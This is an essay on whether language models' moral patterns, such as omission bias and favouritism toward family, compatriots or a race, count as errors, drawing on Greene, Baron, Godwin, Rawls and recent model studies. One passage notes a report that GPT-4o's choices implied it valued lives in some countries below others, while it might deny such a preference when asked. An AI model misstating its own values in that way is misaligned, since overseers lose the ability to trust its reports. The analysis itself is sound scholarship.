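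Greene is right that an experiment can be indispensable to a moral argument without being sufficient for it. But his defence works only where consequentialists and deontologists share the moral premise, and they do not share the one needed to condemn the omission pattern. Deontologists accept that race should not affect a verdict and that pushing someone with a pole is no better than using one's hands, but most of them think it sometimes matters whether someone kills or merely fails to prevent a death. By Greene's own standard, then, a developer needs to find out whether people on both sides regard the particular difference between two versions of a dilemma as morally irrelevant.

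His argument also doesn't settle which judgments should change. If personal force is irrelevant, people should give the same answer about the pole and the trapdoor, but they could do so by accepting both killings or by rejecting both. To show that the deontological judgments are faulty, Greene returns to the dual-process theory. He cites studies in which patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain gave more consequentialist answers, and one in which people did so after they had learned from tricky mathematical problems to distrust their first thoughts. He also compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic settings are efficient for familiar subjects but unreliable for new ones, so he thinks people facing an unfamiliar moral problem should switch to deliberate reasoning, which he associates with consequentialism.

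None of these experiments involved language models, so a developer cannot assume that a model reasons its way to harm-minimising answers but reaches cautious ones by reflex. The camera comparison does suggest a reason to distrust a model's habits in situations unlike those in its training, but that reason applies to any habit, including counting lives and recommending whichever option saves the most.

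### How someone can answer "no" twice

In their paired-frame test, Lee and colleagues assume a specific form of the disputed premise, that an ethical perspective applied consistently "should favor the same substantive outcome even when the framing changes". This is true of any theory that ranks outcomes and requires people to bring about the best one. But many deontological rules govern what each person may or may not do, without ranking outcomes.

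In one version of the lever dilemma, you are standing by the lever with a colleague. In the first case, your colleague waits while you decide whether to divert the trolley, killing one person to save five. In the second, your colleague is about to divert it, and you decide whether to stop them. If you believe that you may not kill an innocent person even to save five, and that you have no duty to stop someone else from doing so when stopping them would let five people die, you might answer "no" in both cases. The one person lives in the first case and dies in the second, but you have applied the same two principles each time. Lee and colleagues would record this pair of answers as omission bias.

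A little algebra shows how much the result depends on the doing–allowing distinction. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of harm in the two outcomes, and suppose that someone gives harm they would do *w* times the weight of equal harm they would allow. In one version, doing nothing allows *x* and acting does *y*, so this person answers "no" when *x* < *wy*. In the other, doing nothing allows *y* and acting does *x*, so they answer "no" when *y* < *wx*. They therefore answer "no" to both whenever

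1/*w* < *x*/*y* < *w*.

A consequentialist gives the two kinds of harm equal weight, so *w* = 1. No value of *x*/*y* then satisfies the condition, and two "no" answers are inconsistent unless the outcomes are equally bad. With *w* = 2, someone should answer "no" twice whenever the worse outcome is less than twice as bad as the other. In the lever dilemma, one outcome is five times as bad, so two "no" answers require a *w* above 5. Treating every pair of "no" answers as an error amounts to assuming that *w* is 1.

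The calculation simplifies deontology, since many deontologists don't think of a constraint as a heavy weight. It also assumes that acting does harm while inaction merely allows it, and whether that is true depends on how the situation arose. When GPT-5 rewrote the dilemmas for Lee and colleagues, it could choose among five ways of setting the second outcome in motion, and some of them support a defence of two "no" answers better than others.

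| Who is about to bring about the outcome | Example | Can a deontologist defend "no" both times? |
|---|---|---|
| The person deciding, who has already arranged it | A debtor has scheduled a repayment | Rarely. Letting your own arrangement run is much like carrying it out |
| A friend or colleague | A friend is about to euthanise the injured deer | Often, if you may not do the act yourself and have no duty to prevent it |
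| An institution or automatic process | A hospital committee is about to allocate a treatment | Sometimes, for example out of respect for a fair procedure |
| A mutual acquaintance | A friend is about to reveal something you know | Often. Your promise of secrecy binds you and not the friend |
| A predecessor in the same job | A previous manager started a process before leaving | Sometimes, depending on what responsibility came with the job |

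The first row shows why it matters who the agent is. Someone who plants a bomb and then declines to defuse it has killed the victims, not just allowed them to die. The harm on both sides of the comparison now gets the weight *w*, which cancels out, so a deontologist should favour the same outcome in both versions, just as a consequentialist does. Lee and colleagues' main rates combine all five kinds of dilemma, but a developer would learn more from separate rates. A pattern that appears only when someone else is about to act could reflect the doing–allowing distinction, while one that is equally strong when the user started the process probably does not.

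The way Lee and colleagues chose their dilemmas makes the distinction harder to see. If the language model playing a Kantian answered "no" to both versions, they assumed it had changed its mind and did not count it as taking a side. They also told the simulated contractualist not to appeal to agent-relative permissions, which allow people to decline to bring about the best outcome because of what doing so would demand of them. Such permissions are one of the main reasons someone might refuse both to act and to intervene. The simulated philosophers only helped select the dilemmas and did not score the models, but the selection cannot show that real deontologists would regard two "no" answers as a mistake.

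In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues asked eight models to state a general moral principle before answering, and six of them gave two "no" answers less often. This may not show that the models lack a settled belief in the doing–allowing distinction, even though one would expect such a belief to survive being stated. The instructions told the models to state their position on the underlying situation without using any action verb from the question. A principle such as "I may not kill, but I need not stop others" is hard to express under that restriction, so the prompt may have steered the models towards judging outcomes.

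Psychologists have had the same difficulty with human participants. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) defines its action and omission dilemmas so that the outcomes match, and notes that these definitions may differ from the philosophical distinction between harming people and failing to help them. Matching the outcomes is a sensible way to isolate the effect of inaction, but the dilemmas may still differ in other morally important ways.

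### Where a deontologist would object too

The argument so far shows that some pairs of "no" answers need not be errors, but it does not cover the model's advice to the two families deciding about surgery, which few deontologists would defend. Warren Quinn's defence of the doing–allowing distinction rests on people's rights against being harmed. A patient who agrees to a risky operation has waived the relevant right, and nobody is sacrificing the patient to benefit someone else. The family considering cancelling also scheduled the operation itself, so it cannot say that the operation is somebody else's doing.

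A defender might point out that a scheduled operation is evidence in favor of operating, since a doctor has presumably examined the patient and recommended it. That is a good reason to hesitate before cancelling, and it would be useful for a model to mention it. But it concerns the patient's likely outcome, not the distinction between doing and allowing. Lee and colleagues also exclude it in their example by stipulating that the condition, risks and benefits are the same.

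Deontologists recognise duties to aid as well as duties not to harm, so the second "no" is harder to justify than it first appears. Suppose your friend is about to euthanise the deer and you think this would be seriously wrong. You can prevent it by saying a word, and most people who believe in any duty to help would say that you should. In the lever dilemma, however, stopping your colleague costs five lives. A convincing defence of two "no" answers therefore has to explain both why you may not bring about the outcome and why you need not prevent it. For many everyday dilemmas, there is no such explanation. Nobody's rights are at stake in whether to leave a phone call, and a model that always recommends continuing whatever the user is already doing isn't following a recognisable moral rule.

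Even where the distinction applies, a model can give it too much weight. Baron and Ritov define omission bias to include a preference for harm caused by omission over "equal or lesser harm" caused by acts. The vaccination experiment described earlier shows how to measure this weight, *w*. The risk from the flu was 10 in 10,000, so someone who accepts a vaccine risk of at most 5 in 10,000 gives vaccine deaths twice the weight of flu deaths (*w* = 10/5 = 2). Someone who accepts at most 1 in 10,000 has a *w* of 10. Those who would accept no risk have no finite *w*, since they would let any number of children die of flu to avoid causing one death by vaccination.

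A few deontologists hold that certain acts are forbidden whatever the consequences, but they usually cite acts such as killing or torturing an innocent person, rather than giving a child a vaccine that makes the child safer. A developer can vary only the harm to test whether a model gives too much weight to the difference between acting and not acting. If the model advises against the vaccine when its risk is 9 in 10,000 but recommends it at 5 in 10,000, its caution is modest. If it still advises against the vaccine at 1 in 100,000, the developer can call this a mistake without settling the dispute between consequentialists and deontologists. Lee and colleagues could not make this comparison because the two outcomes in each of their pairs are fixed.

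### Baron's case that the pattern is an error

Some researchers who speak of bias do state their moral premise and argue for it. Baron, for example, asks which norms we have reason to want others to follow. He imagines a girl who has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying of a disease. A vaccine would prevent the disease but has a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing her. She wants to live, so she has reason to want whoever makes the decision to vaccinate her. If that person declines because of a scruple against imposing risks by acting, she is left with the higher risk of death. When Baron presented people with an argument of this kind, most of the bias disappeared.

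This is persuasive, but partly because the same girl faces both risks. A contractualist could reach the same conclusion, since she could hardly object to a principle that halves her chance of dying. In the lever dilemma, the harm falls on one person and the benefits go to five others, and that person has an obvious reason to want a norm against diverting trolleys towards bystanders. Baron deliberately leaves open how to weigh one person's goals against another's, because his examples do not require it, but deontologists think much of their disagreement with consequentialists is about how to do this weighing.

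Baron also explains why people might hold mistaken views about omissions. Harmful acts are usually more intentional than harmful omissions, so a rule against harmful acts works well in most situations. People then become attached to the rule and apply it even when the act and the omission are equally intentional. He compares them to students who learn that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height, then use the formula for shapes it doesn't fit. He thinks philosophers therefore should not treat intuitions about cases as data that a moral theory must explain.

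The comparison has the same weakness that Berker found in the argument from mental shortcuts. A teacher can measure the area of a trapezium and show that the formula gives the wrong answer. To show that people apply a moral rule too widely, one must already know which cases it properly covers. Baron writes that alternatives to consequentialism "invariably lead to consequences that are less good", and he judges consequences by how far people achieve their goals. A deontologist can agree that respecting a constraint sometimes makes the outcome worse and still think it right to respect it. The theory of overextended rules may correctly explain how people acquired their convictions, but it cannot by itself show that those convictions are false.

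Baron allows one kind of exception that is consistent with his own principles. Suppose most people would want doctors to withdraw life support in certain conditions but would not want to be actively killed. A doctor who does not know a particular patient's wishes then has reason to treat the two differently, because doing so serves the patient's probable goals. The distinction matters here only because patients care about it, and Baron doubts that people have such preferences in general.

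Baron's later work with Geoffrey Goodwin complicates the idea that researchers are measuring a simple defect. In 2017, Gawronski and colleagues tried to separate three influences on people's answers to moral dilemmas: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction or action. Baron and Goodwin criticised this method in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2020), and they have suggested that much of what it counts as inaction bias reflects people's endorsement of particular deontological rules. A rule such as "do no harm" usually refers to acts, so someone who follows it will often favour doing nothing without having any general preference for inaction. When Baron and Goodwin reanalysed the data, they found that people's readiness to choose action in one type of dilemma hardly predicted their readiness to choose it in the others, which would be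 surprising if a single general preference were at work.

This is a significant concession from researchers who use the word "bias", although it does not commit them to thinking the rules are correct. Baron and Goodwin want to explain why people choose options with worse consequences than the alternatives, and for that purpose they count any influence other than consequences as deontological. They accept that other definitions are reasonable. But if a model's answers express a rule such as "do no harm", a developer who calls those answers biased is rejecting the rule and needs a moral argument for doing so.

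The two also describe a dilemma that distinguishes a rule from a bare preference for inaction more clearly. A health provider can offer all its members a screening test that would save 1,000 lives, or offer half of them, chosen at random, a better test that would save 1,100. The experimenter can present either option as the existing plan and ask whether to switch. Whichever plan is already in place, a person who cares most about equality should choose the test for everyone, and a person who wants to save the most lives should choose the better test. A model that keeps to the existing plan both times is following neither principle. A developer that found this pattern in many dilemmas of the same type would have good evidence of a preference for inaction that the rules in question do not explain.

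### Consequentialism is neither necessary nor sufficient

The charge against developers assumes that the omission pattern is an error only by a consequentialist standard. This is true of only some dilemmas. A developer who corrects a model's advice about scheduled surgery, or its refusal to accept a tiny risk from a vaccine, can give reasons that a deontologist would accept. But if a model answers "no" to both versions of the lever dilemma, a developer who wants it to favour the same outcome in each needs consequentialism, or something close to it, to justify the correction.

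Accepting consequentialism does not show that omission bias should be corrected either. A consequentialist judges a model's habits by their effects, and a habit of restraint may have good effects if the model is often wrong about the facts. Suppose a model is deciding whether to override an existing arrangement. Overriding will save one life if the model has understood the situation correctly and cause two deaths if it has not, so overriding is worthwhile only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. Imagine that the model believes it is right in 90 per cent of such cases but is right in only 60 per cent. It would override the arrangement every time, and in every hundred cases it would save 60 lives and cause 80 deaths. A model that always left things alone would pass up 60 chances to save a life, but 20 fewer people would die overall.

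Baron and Greene could both accept this reasoning. Baron separates the ideal standard for judging decisions from the practical rules people should follow given their limitations, and allows that sometimes no better practical rule may exist. He also warns that trying to correct thinking that is not really mistaken can make it worse, but adds that psychologists who wait for certainty will leave real errors in place. Greene agrees with the philosopher R. M. Hare that consequentialism can justify policies that do not look consequentialist, and thinks that people's automatic moral responses are right most of the time.

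The consequentialist case for restraint depends on the existing arrangement being better than the model's own judgment, perhaps because someone better informed made it, or on mistakes of inaction being easier to reverse. If a debtor's bank scheduled a payment by accident, the schedule doesn't reflect anyone's better judgment. Restraint also matters more when an AI system can cancel the payment itself than when it is advising a person who can check the facts first. A consequentialist developer might therefore keep the pattern in a system that acts on its own and remove it from one that only gives advice.

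A deontologist and a consequentialist could agree today, for different reasons, that a particular system should keep its reluctance to intervene. The consequentialist would lose their main reason once the system judged the facts as reliably as the people whose arrangements it was reluctant to disturb. That improvement would not remove the reason of the deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong even for someone who has all the facts right.

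## Judging partiality patterns by the same test

A tester can look for favouritism much as Lee and colleagues looked for a preference for inaction. The tester describes a case where the user can help only one of two people, then swaps which of them is the user's sister. If the model recommends helping the sister both times, its advice depends on the relationship. A developer who calls this an error must assume that the relationship is morally irrelevant. Testing cannot establish that premise, just as brain scans could not establish the one Berker found missing.

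Impartiality doesn't divide moral theories as neatly as the doing–allowing distinction does. Consequentialists, Kantians and contractualists all regard impartiality as central to morality, but most Kantians and contractualists think a father may save his own child before a stranger's. A developer can therefore correctly say that all the main theories value impartiality, but this doesn't justify training such partiality out of an AI system.

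### Several kinds of impartiality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, under which someone is impartial in a certain respect towards a certain group if what they do in that respect is not influenced by which members benefit or suffer. A professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee can be impartial among her children in the care she gives them, and among the candidates in judging their merit, while caring far more for her children than for anyone else's. Asking whether she or a model is impartial makes sense only if we specify towards which group and in what respect.

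Brad Hooker distinguishes three ways morality can be impartial. People can (1) apply a rule impartially, whatever it says, (2) choose their rules from an impartial standpoint, or (3) use equal concern for everyone's good to guide each decision directly. Parents who follow the rule that they must look after their own children are partial, but the rule can still be impartial in the first two ways. A court can apply it to all parents alike, and an impartial legislator might choose it because children do better when someone in particular is responsible for them.

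Equal concern makes the relationship irrelevant to what the parent should do only when it is applied directly to the parent's choice. Agent-neutral act consequentialism applies it this way, because it requires every act to have the best available outcome. Brian Barry complained that this theory extends to all of life a standard that common sense applies to judges and bureaucrats at work. Contractualists instead apply impartiality to the choice of rules. Few people could reasonably reject a rule that lets parents feed their own children first, at least while other children have enough to eat, because everyone has been a child and nearly everyone has people they want to favour.

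Kantians start from the equal dignity of persons. According to Cottingham's *Impartiality* (1998), their tradition tends to leave open how much partiality this allows. Aristotelians justify partiality more directly, through virtues such as friendship that people need in order to develop as human beings.

### Godwin's burning building and its critics

In 1793 William Godwin imagined a burning building from which a rescuer has time to save either Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, or a chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, because he is about to write *Telemachus*, a book that will make thousands of readers wiser and happier. Godwin then supposes that the chambermaid is the rescuer's wife or mother. He asks what magic there is in the word "my" and insists that the rescuer should still save Fénelon.

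Godwin holds both that the rescuer should save whoever will do more good and that being the rescuer's mother gives a person no extra claim to be saved. Someone could accept the second view and reject the first. John Taurek argued that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five should toss a coin, since this gives everyone an equal chance. The lifeguard would be impartial, but most consequentialists would strongly object to the coin toss. A developer can therefore train a model to be impartial without making it consequentialist.

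Bernard Williams attacked the kind of reasoning Godwin recommends. In his example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If the man reflects that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough. The objection also applies to gentler theories that permit the rescue by appeal to an impartial rule.

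Defenders of those theories can reasonably reply that the theories explain what makes the rescue right, and don't require the man to think about that explanation while his wife drowns. This reply also limits what Williams's example can show about a model that gives advice. People who ask for advice are already deliberating, so an adviser has to spell out the thought that the husband was better off not having.

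Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a friendship involves seeing your friend's needs as giving you reasons to act that a stranger's similar needs do not. Someone who saw no such reasons might find the friend useful or pleasant but would not value the friendship itself. People can hardly avoid valuing some relationships this way, so Scheffler thinks a morality that rejected all partiality would conflict with human nature and be incoherent. *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance* (2026) summarises his position as the view that responsibilities arising from relationships are real, but considerations of justice limit them.

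Godwin could answer that people who value their relationships believe those relationships give them reasons for partiality, but that this belief is false. Scheffler's argument has more force against a theory that asks people to live without the belief. The argument also doesn't establish which ties are worth valuing, so it doesn't exclude the racial ties that a white supremacist values.

Many consequentialists would rather not defend Godwin's verdict as a guide to ordinary life. Mill argued that favouring particular people is usually the best way to do good, and Peter Railton and Frank Jackson developed the argument. Railton's "sophisticated" consequentialist rarely thinks about the general good when deciding what to do, and behaves much like anyone else. Jackson compares the problem to policing a football crowd, where officers who each watch one section may keep better order than officers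 who all try to watch everyone. Similarly, a person may do the most good by concentrating on a few people whose needs they know.

The strength of this defence depends on the facts of each case. It covers a parent who reads to her own children instead of looking for the child in the neighbourhood who would benefit most. It is much weaker for a parent who spends money on a third foreign holiday when a donation could save a child abroad, which is why Peter Singer thinks that people in rich countries face something like Godwin's choice every day. A consequentialist developer would have good reason to leave most of a model's advice about family life alone, but to change its advice to wealthy users about their spare money.

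### From one's child to one's race

Favouring one's own child is the least contested form of partiality. The child depends on its parents, who have usually accepted responsibility for it, and common morality treats caring for it as a duty, not just a permission. People disagree about how far the duty extends. Seglow (2017), in *Parental partiality and justice*, describes two ways to reconcile parental partiality with a commitment to equality. One gives parents only the right to a valuable kind of relationship with their children, which would protect reading bedtime stories but perhaps not leaving a large inheritance. The other defines what parents may do for their children as already subject to moral limits, possibly including equality.

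People choose their friends, and friends depend on each other less than small children depend on their parents. Most people who accept partiality see favouring a friend as permitted more often than required, although someone who never favoured a friend would hardly count as one.

The dispute over favoring compatriots is no longer mainly between consequentialists and their opponents. Many people regard loyalty to one's country as a virtue, and defenders of this loyalty point out that citizens obey the same laws and pay for each other's schools. But most citizens have never met each other, and few did anything to earn their citizenship. Charles Jones, who shares Rawls's concern with just institutions, sees no reason to confine that concern to a single state. Amartya Sen adds that a procedure can be impartial among the members of a society and still neglect everyone outside it.

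Someone who favours members of his own race may say he is only doing what parents do. Demanding consistency is not enough to refute him. Kantians require moral judgments to be universalizable, which means roughly that they must not depend on who is making them. On the weakest reading, a racist meets this requirement if he sincerely thinks that everyone, including the people he would disadvantage, ought to agree with him. On a stronger reading, he would also have to endorse the judgment if he belonged to the other race, and he almost certainly wouldn't. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few moral judgments of any kind would pass that test from every perspective.

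A better answer starts from what justifies partiality elsewhere. A parent and child share a history, and the child needs the parent. Two people of the same race may share only a classification, which isn't a relationship of the kind Scheffler's argument requires. Contractualists can add that nearly everyone gains from a rule that lets parents put their own children first, but people from less powerful groups could reasonably reject a rule that lets everyone favour their own race. Consequentialists can argue that racial favouritism deepens disadvantage without bringing the benefits of close personal care.

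These reasons apply more strongly in some cases than in others. Most compatriots are also strangers to one another, which helps to explain why national partiality is so controversial. Rich parents who favor their own children also deepen disadvantage. Members of a persecuted minority who help each other share more than a classification, so one can condemn racism and still defend what they do.

A test that only swaps the people cannot distinguish a model that changes its advice when a patient becomes the user's sister from one that changes its advice when the patient becomes white. The two models could get the same score, although only the second model's change is an error under all the theories discussed here.

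### Whose relationship it is

A mother has a special reason to help her son that neither her neighbour nor a language model has. Whether the model should take that reason into account depends on whether it is advising her or making its own decision.

Suppose a mother asks a model whether to spend her savings on her son's treatment or donate them to a hospital that would use the money to save two strangers. The decision is hers. If she has a special reason to help her son, advice that gives all three patients equal weight ignores a reason that bears on what she should do. A model that recognises this reason in every parent still treats parents impartially because it applies the same rule to each, even though the rule favours a different child for each parent.

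Suppose a hospital uses a model to allocate its last intensive-care bed. The model has no child of its own to favour, and the hospital has a duty to all its patients. Deontologists and consequentialists may disagree about whether to save the most lives or give everyone an equal chance, but neither would let the outcome depend on which patient's mother was typing the request. Under common-sense morality, judges and umpires must also be impartial in their work, though they may favour their own families at home.

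An AI assistant that acts for one user falls between these cases, like a lawyer acting for a client. It can book the earliest appointment for the user's mother without first finding out who needs it more, because the user would be allowed to do the same. But it should not lie about the mother's symptoms to get her ahead of other patients, since that would be wrong for the user too.

Godwin would object that the distinction between adviser and agent assumes the point at issue. If he is right, the mother has no special reason, and a model that responds as if she does repeats her mistake. A consequentialist could add that a model advises millions of people, so the effects of its habits are more like those of a public policy than of a friend's advice. Godwin's objection does show that respecting a user's reasons requires some view about which reasons users have, but this is true for everyone.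 An employer who wants to hire only people of his own race may be just as sincere as the mother, and an adviser who treats the two differently relies on a moral judgment about what each relationship justifies.

### How models treat family and friends

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which helping someone means breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. In another version, the hostages are "your family". The researchers measured how much such changes raised the probability that a model would choose to break the rule.

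In a survey of 132 people using 20 of the scenarios, the share choosing to break the rule rose by 12 percentage points, from 57 to 69 per cent. In models tested on 108 scenarios, the average increase ranged from 3 points for Alibaba's Qwen models to 7 for DeepSeek's. Some of this difference may come from the different sets of scenarios. The gap was also small for DeepSeek's two largest models, which moved by almost 11 points.

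A small increase does not necessarily mean that a model is impartial. Many deontologists think parents have stronger reasons to help their own children but no more right to kill for them. A model that followed this view would barely change its answer when the hostages became family, but it might still advise someone to spend a free Saturday helping their sister instead of a stranger. To measure partiality separately, a developer would need dilemmas in which nobody has to break a rule.

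*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes closer to the distinction between adviser and agent. The researchers told six models that someone had witnessed an offence by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The offences ranged from shoving someone or padding an expense claim by $20 to serious assault and burglary. In 1,296 prompts, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the offence, whether people do report it, or whether the model itself would. On average, the models said that reporting was right, and that they would do it, more than 90 per cent of the time. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when they were close to the offender.

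The researchers regard this as an inconsistency, but it may not be one, because a person can expect others to shield their relatives and also think that they shouldn't. We can learn even less about partiality from the model's own decision. The offender is the witness's brother or friend, not the model's, so the model has no loyalty to set aside. The question about what is right comes closest to asking for advice, but even there "yes" may mean only that reporting is permissible. In that case, staying silent about a son's $20 offence might be permissible too. The researchers warn against training models towards a single answer, since discounting loyalty can be coherent and still favour some cultures over others.

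*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave users in ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, on matters such as arranged marriage and a career that one's parents oppose. Two other models rated the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than answers to the World Values Survey from the same countries. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, while for Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers.

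The benchmark is rough. For example, it uses attitudes to divorce as a proxy for attitudes to arranged marriage, and the two models' ratings agreed only moderately. Individualism also differs from impartiality. Advising users to pursue their chosen career against their parents' wishes may give too little weight to family duties, but it does so in the users' own favour. A classic utilitarian would count the parents' happiness as fully as the users'. A developer who responded to this pattern by training the model to be more impartial would be addressing the wrong problem.

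### When the bias runs towards impartiality

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had models from six developers rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The descriptions draw on Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The models differed most from a nationally representative sample of Americans on loyalty, judging violations less severely. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average overall. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, are now well out of date.

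These models are biased against loyalty if bias means departing from ordinary human judgment, and a developer should then make them more partial. If bias instead means departing from equal concern for everyone, the Americans are the biased ones. The ratings do not show which standard is right. A developer who corrects favouritism towards a user's sister because impartial theories reject it, and then corrects low loyalty scores because most people disagree with them, has switched standards.

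It is also unclear how far the loyalty scores reflect impartiality. In one description, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Someone could think this hardly matters and still believe parents must put their children first. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly, and further tests would have to separate the two.

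Earlier models leaned in different directions. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 15 models from 2023 and 2024 agreed with demanding impartial principles, such as the claim that it is wrong to keep money you don't need when it could greatly help others. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 3.65 for people, 6.14 for Google's small Gemma 1.1, 3.64 for GPT-4 and 3.13 for Claude 3 Opus. Most of the models also rejected harming innocent people for the greater good more firmly than people did, so those that scored high on impartiality accepted one part of utilitarianism while resisting another.

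Developers may have caused some of these patterns. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. It found that base models already distinguish loyalty from other moral concerns, and that later training "selectively rewired" this structure. A low weight on loyalty could therefore be a side effect of training for something else.

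### Favouritism in a model that allocates

A model that distributes lives or money has no compatriots, so national loyalty cannot justify its favoring one country over another. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan, although it might deny any such preference when asked directly. Defending this ranking would require a morally relevant difference between the people, such as greater need, and the implied values do not supply one. These values may also be unstable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences between countries shift with the deployment context, so a hospital or aid agency would have to test a model in the role it will have.

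Some differences between countries are easier to justify. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), models set different compensation for a one-hour delay by country. Wages, prices and the cost of a delay all vary, so some variation is reasonable, but it can also look as though some people's time counts for less. The researchers take no side on which approach is fair. Where prices differ, a developer who tells a model to ignore nationality still has to decide whether it should pay everyone the same sum or a sum that buys the same amount.

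## Correcting only what every theory condemns

A developer might find that a model favours its users' relatives and also favours white patients. One response is to correct only the racial favouritism, because all the main theories condemn it, while most of them accept some favouritism within families. Under the common-ground rule, which generalises this response, developers should correct only those moral patterns that every theory under consideration condemns.

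The rule seems to answer the critic. If utilitarians, Kantians and everyone else on the list would welcome a correction, the developer can make it without assuming that any one of them is right.

Here, a theory condemns a pattern if it implies that the feature the model responds to should not change the verdict in that way. The developer may correct a pattern only if every theory on the list condemns it, so one theory that accepts the pattern, or has no settled view of it, is enough to block the correction. Adding a theory to the list can shrink the set of correctable patterns but never enlarge it. The rule does not require the developer to correct every pattern in the set, and it does not specify which verdict a corrected model should give.

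### Where the idea comes from

The closest precedent is a paper about people, *Moral Enhancement* (Douglas 2008), which asks whether someone could permissibly take a drug that gave them better motives. Philosophers disagree about which motives are good. Some think the best motive is correct moral reasoning, while others emphasise feelings such as sympathy. Douglas therefore looked for "counter-moral emotions", which either interfere with all the candidate good motives or are uncontroversially bad motives themselves. His examples are the impulse towards violent aggression and a strong aversion to certain racial groups. The aversion can distort someone's reasoning when they try to weigh people's claims fairly, and can also stop them from feeling sympathy, so weakening it would be an improvement on either view.

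In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2011) later described this as an attempt "to find some common ground". He imagined a judge who was raised in a racist environment and knows that his emotional responses incline him to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants. A drug that reduced this bias could make the judge morally better, whichever account of good motives is right.

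Douglas's argument supports the claim that common ground exists, though he is cautious about it. He suspects that his two examples would qualify for many people, but he claims only that weakening some emotions would sometimes be an improvement. He does not argue that people should change *only* such emotions, as the common-ground rule requires. He also assumes that the person chooses the drug freely and that it has no side effects, whereas a developer changes a model that other people will use and cannot assume that the change will have no side effects.

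John Rawls is the best-known source of the idea that people with different moral outlooks can support the same principles. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked what could keep a democracy stable when its citizens disagree about religion and morality. He hoped for a conception of justice that each group could endorse for its own moral reasons, because a truce based only on people's interests, which he called a modus vivendi, would depend on circumstances that might change.

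This supports the idea that people can share a principle without sharing its foundations. But Rawls wanted agreement on positive principles for a society's main institutions, not a list of things that everyone rejects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, he also thought that citizens should justify those principles from shared political ideas, without examining one another's doctrines. A developer who follows the common-ground rule instead examines each theory and looks for overlaps.

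Rawls looked for abstract principles that could unite people who disagree about particular cases, but Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, was more interested in people who agree about a case and disagree about the theory behind it. People may agree to protect an endangered species, for example, though some value it for its own sake and others want to preserve a stable ecosystem or a possible source of medicines. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission could not settle whether punishment should follow desert or deterrence, so they reached one by basing their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

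Sunstein thinks such agreements suit courts partly because the court doesn't reject the losing side's whole outlook. Losers "lose a decision, but not the world". This supports correcting a model one pattern at a time without adopting a general theory, but it doesn't show that the corrections will be good. Sunstein warns that the commission may have built past judges' ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines. Judges must also decide every case before them, even when they cannot agree, whereas under the common-ground rule a developer who finds no agreement should leave the model as it is.

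*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies ideas of this kind to AI. Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else of it, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on them. He therefore sees the task as finding a fair way to choose principles. One candidate is the doctrine of human rights, which people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have defended for different reasons. But the rights with the widest support are rights not to be harmed, and these do little to help a designer choose between goals. Rights to goods such as health care would help more, but fewer people accept them.

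Apparent agreement can also conceal disagreement. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including justice and fairness, but substantial differences over what they meant. He concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus about AI "may be premature". His argument supports the motive behind the common-ground rule more than the rule itself. He also considers other fair procedures, such as combining people's views by voting, or asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position or moral beliefs.

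### Seven patterns and five theories

The table applies the rule to seven patterns, using the five perspectives from Lee and colleagues' test, with utilitarianism representing consequentialism. "Allows" means most adherents accept the pattern in ordinary cases. "Divided" means adherents disagree or the theory gives no clear answer.

| Pattern | Classic utilitarianism | Kantian deontology | Contractualism | Virtue ethics | Care ethics | May the developer correct it? |
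|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to yes–no wording | condemns | condemns | condemns | condemns | condemns | yes |
| Sensitivity to option order | condemns | condemns | condemns | condemns | condemns | yes |
| Inaction where only an administrative default differs | condemns | condemns | condemns | condemns | condemns | yes |
| Inaction where acting would mean killing | condemns | allows | divided | divided | divided | no |
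| Favouring one's child | divided | allows | allows | allows | allows | no |
| Favouring compatriots | divided | divided | divided | divided | divided | no |
| Favouring a race | condemns | condemns | condemns | condemns | condemns | yes |

The first two rows are easy because the wording of a question and the order of its options are not reasons for doing anything. If two actions are equally good, a utilitarian will not mind which one the model picks, but the model should say that either will do.

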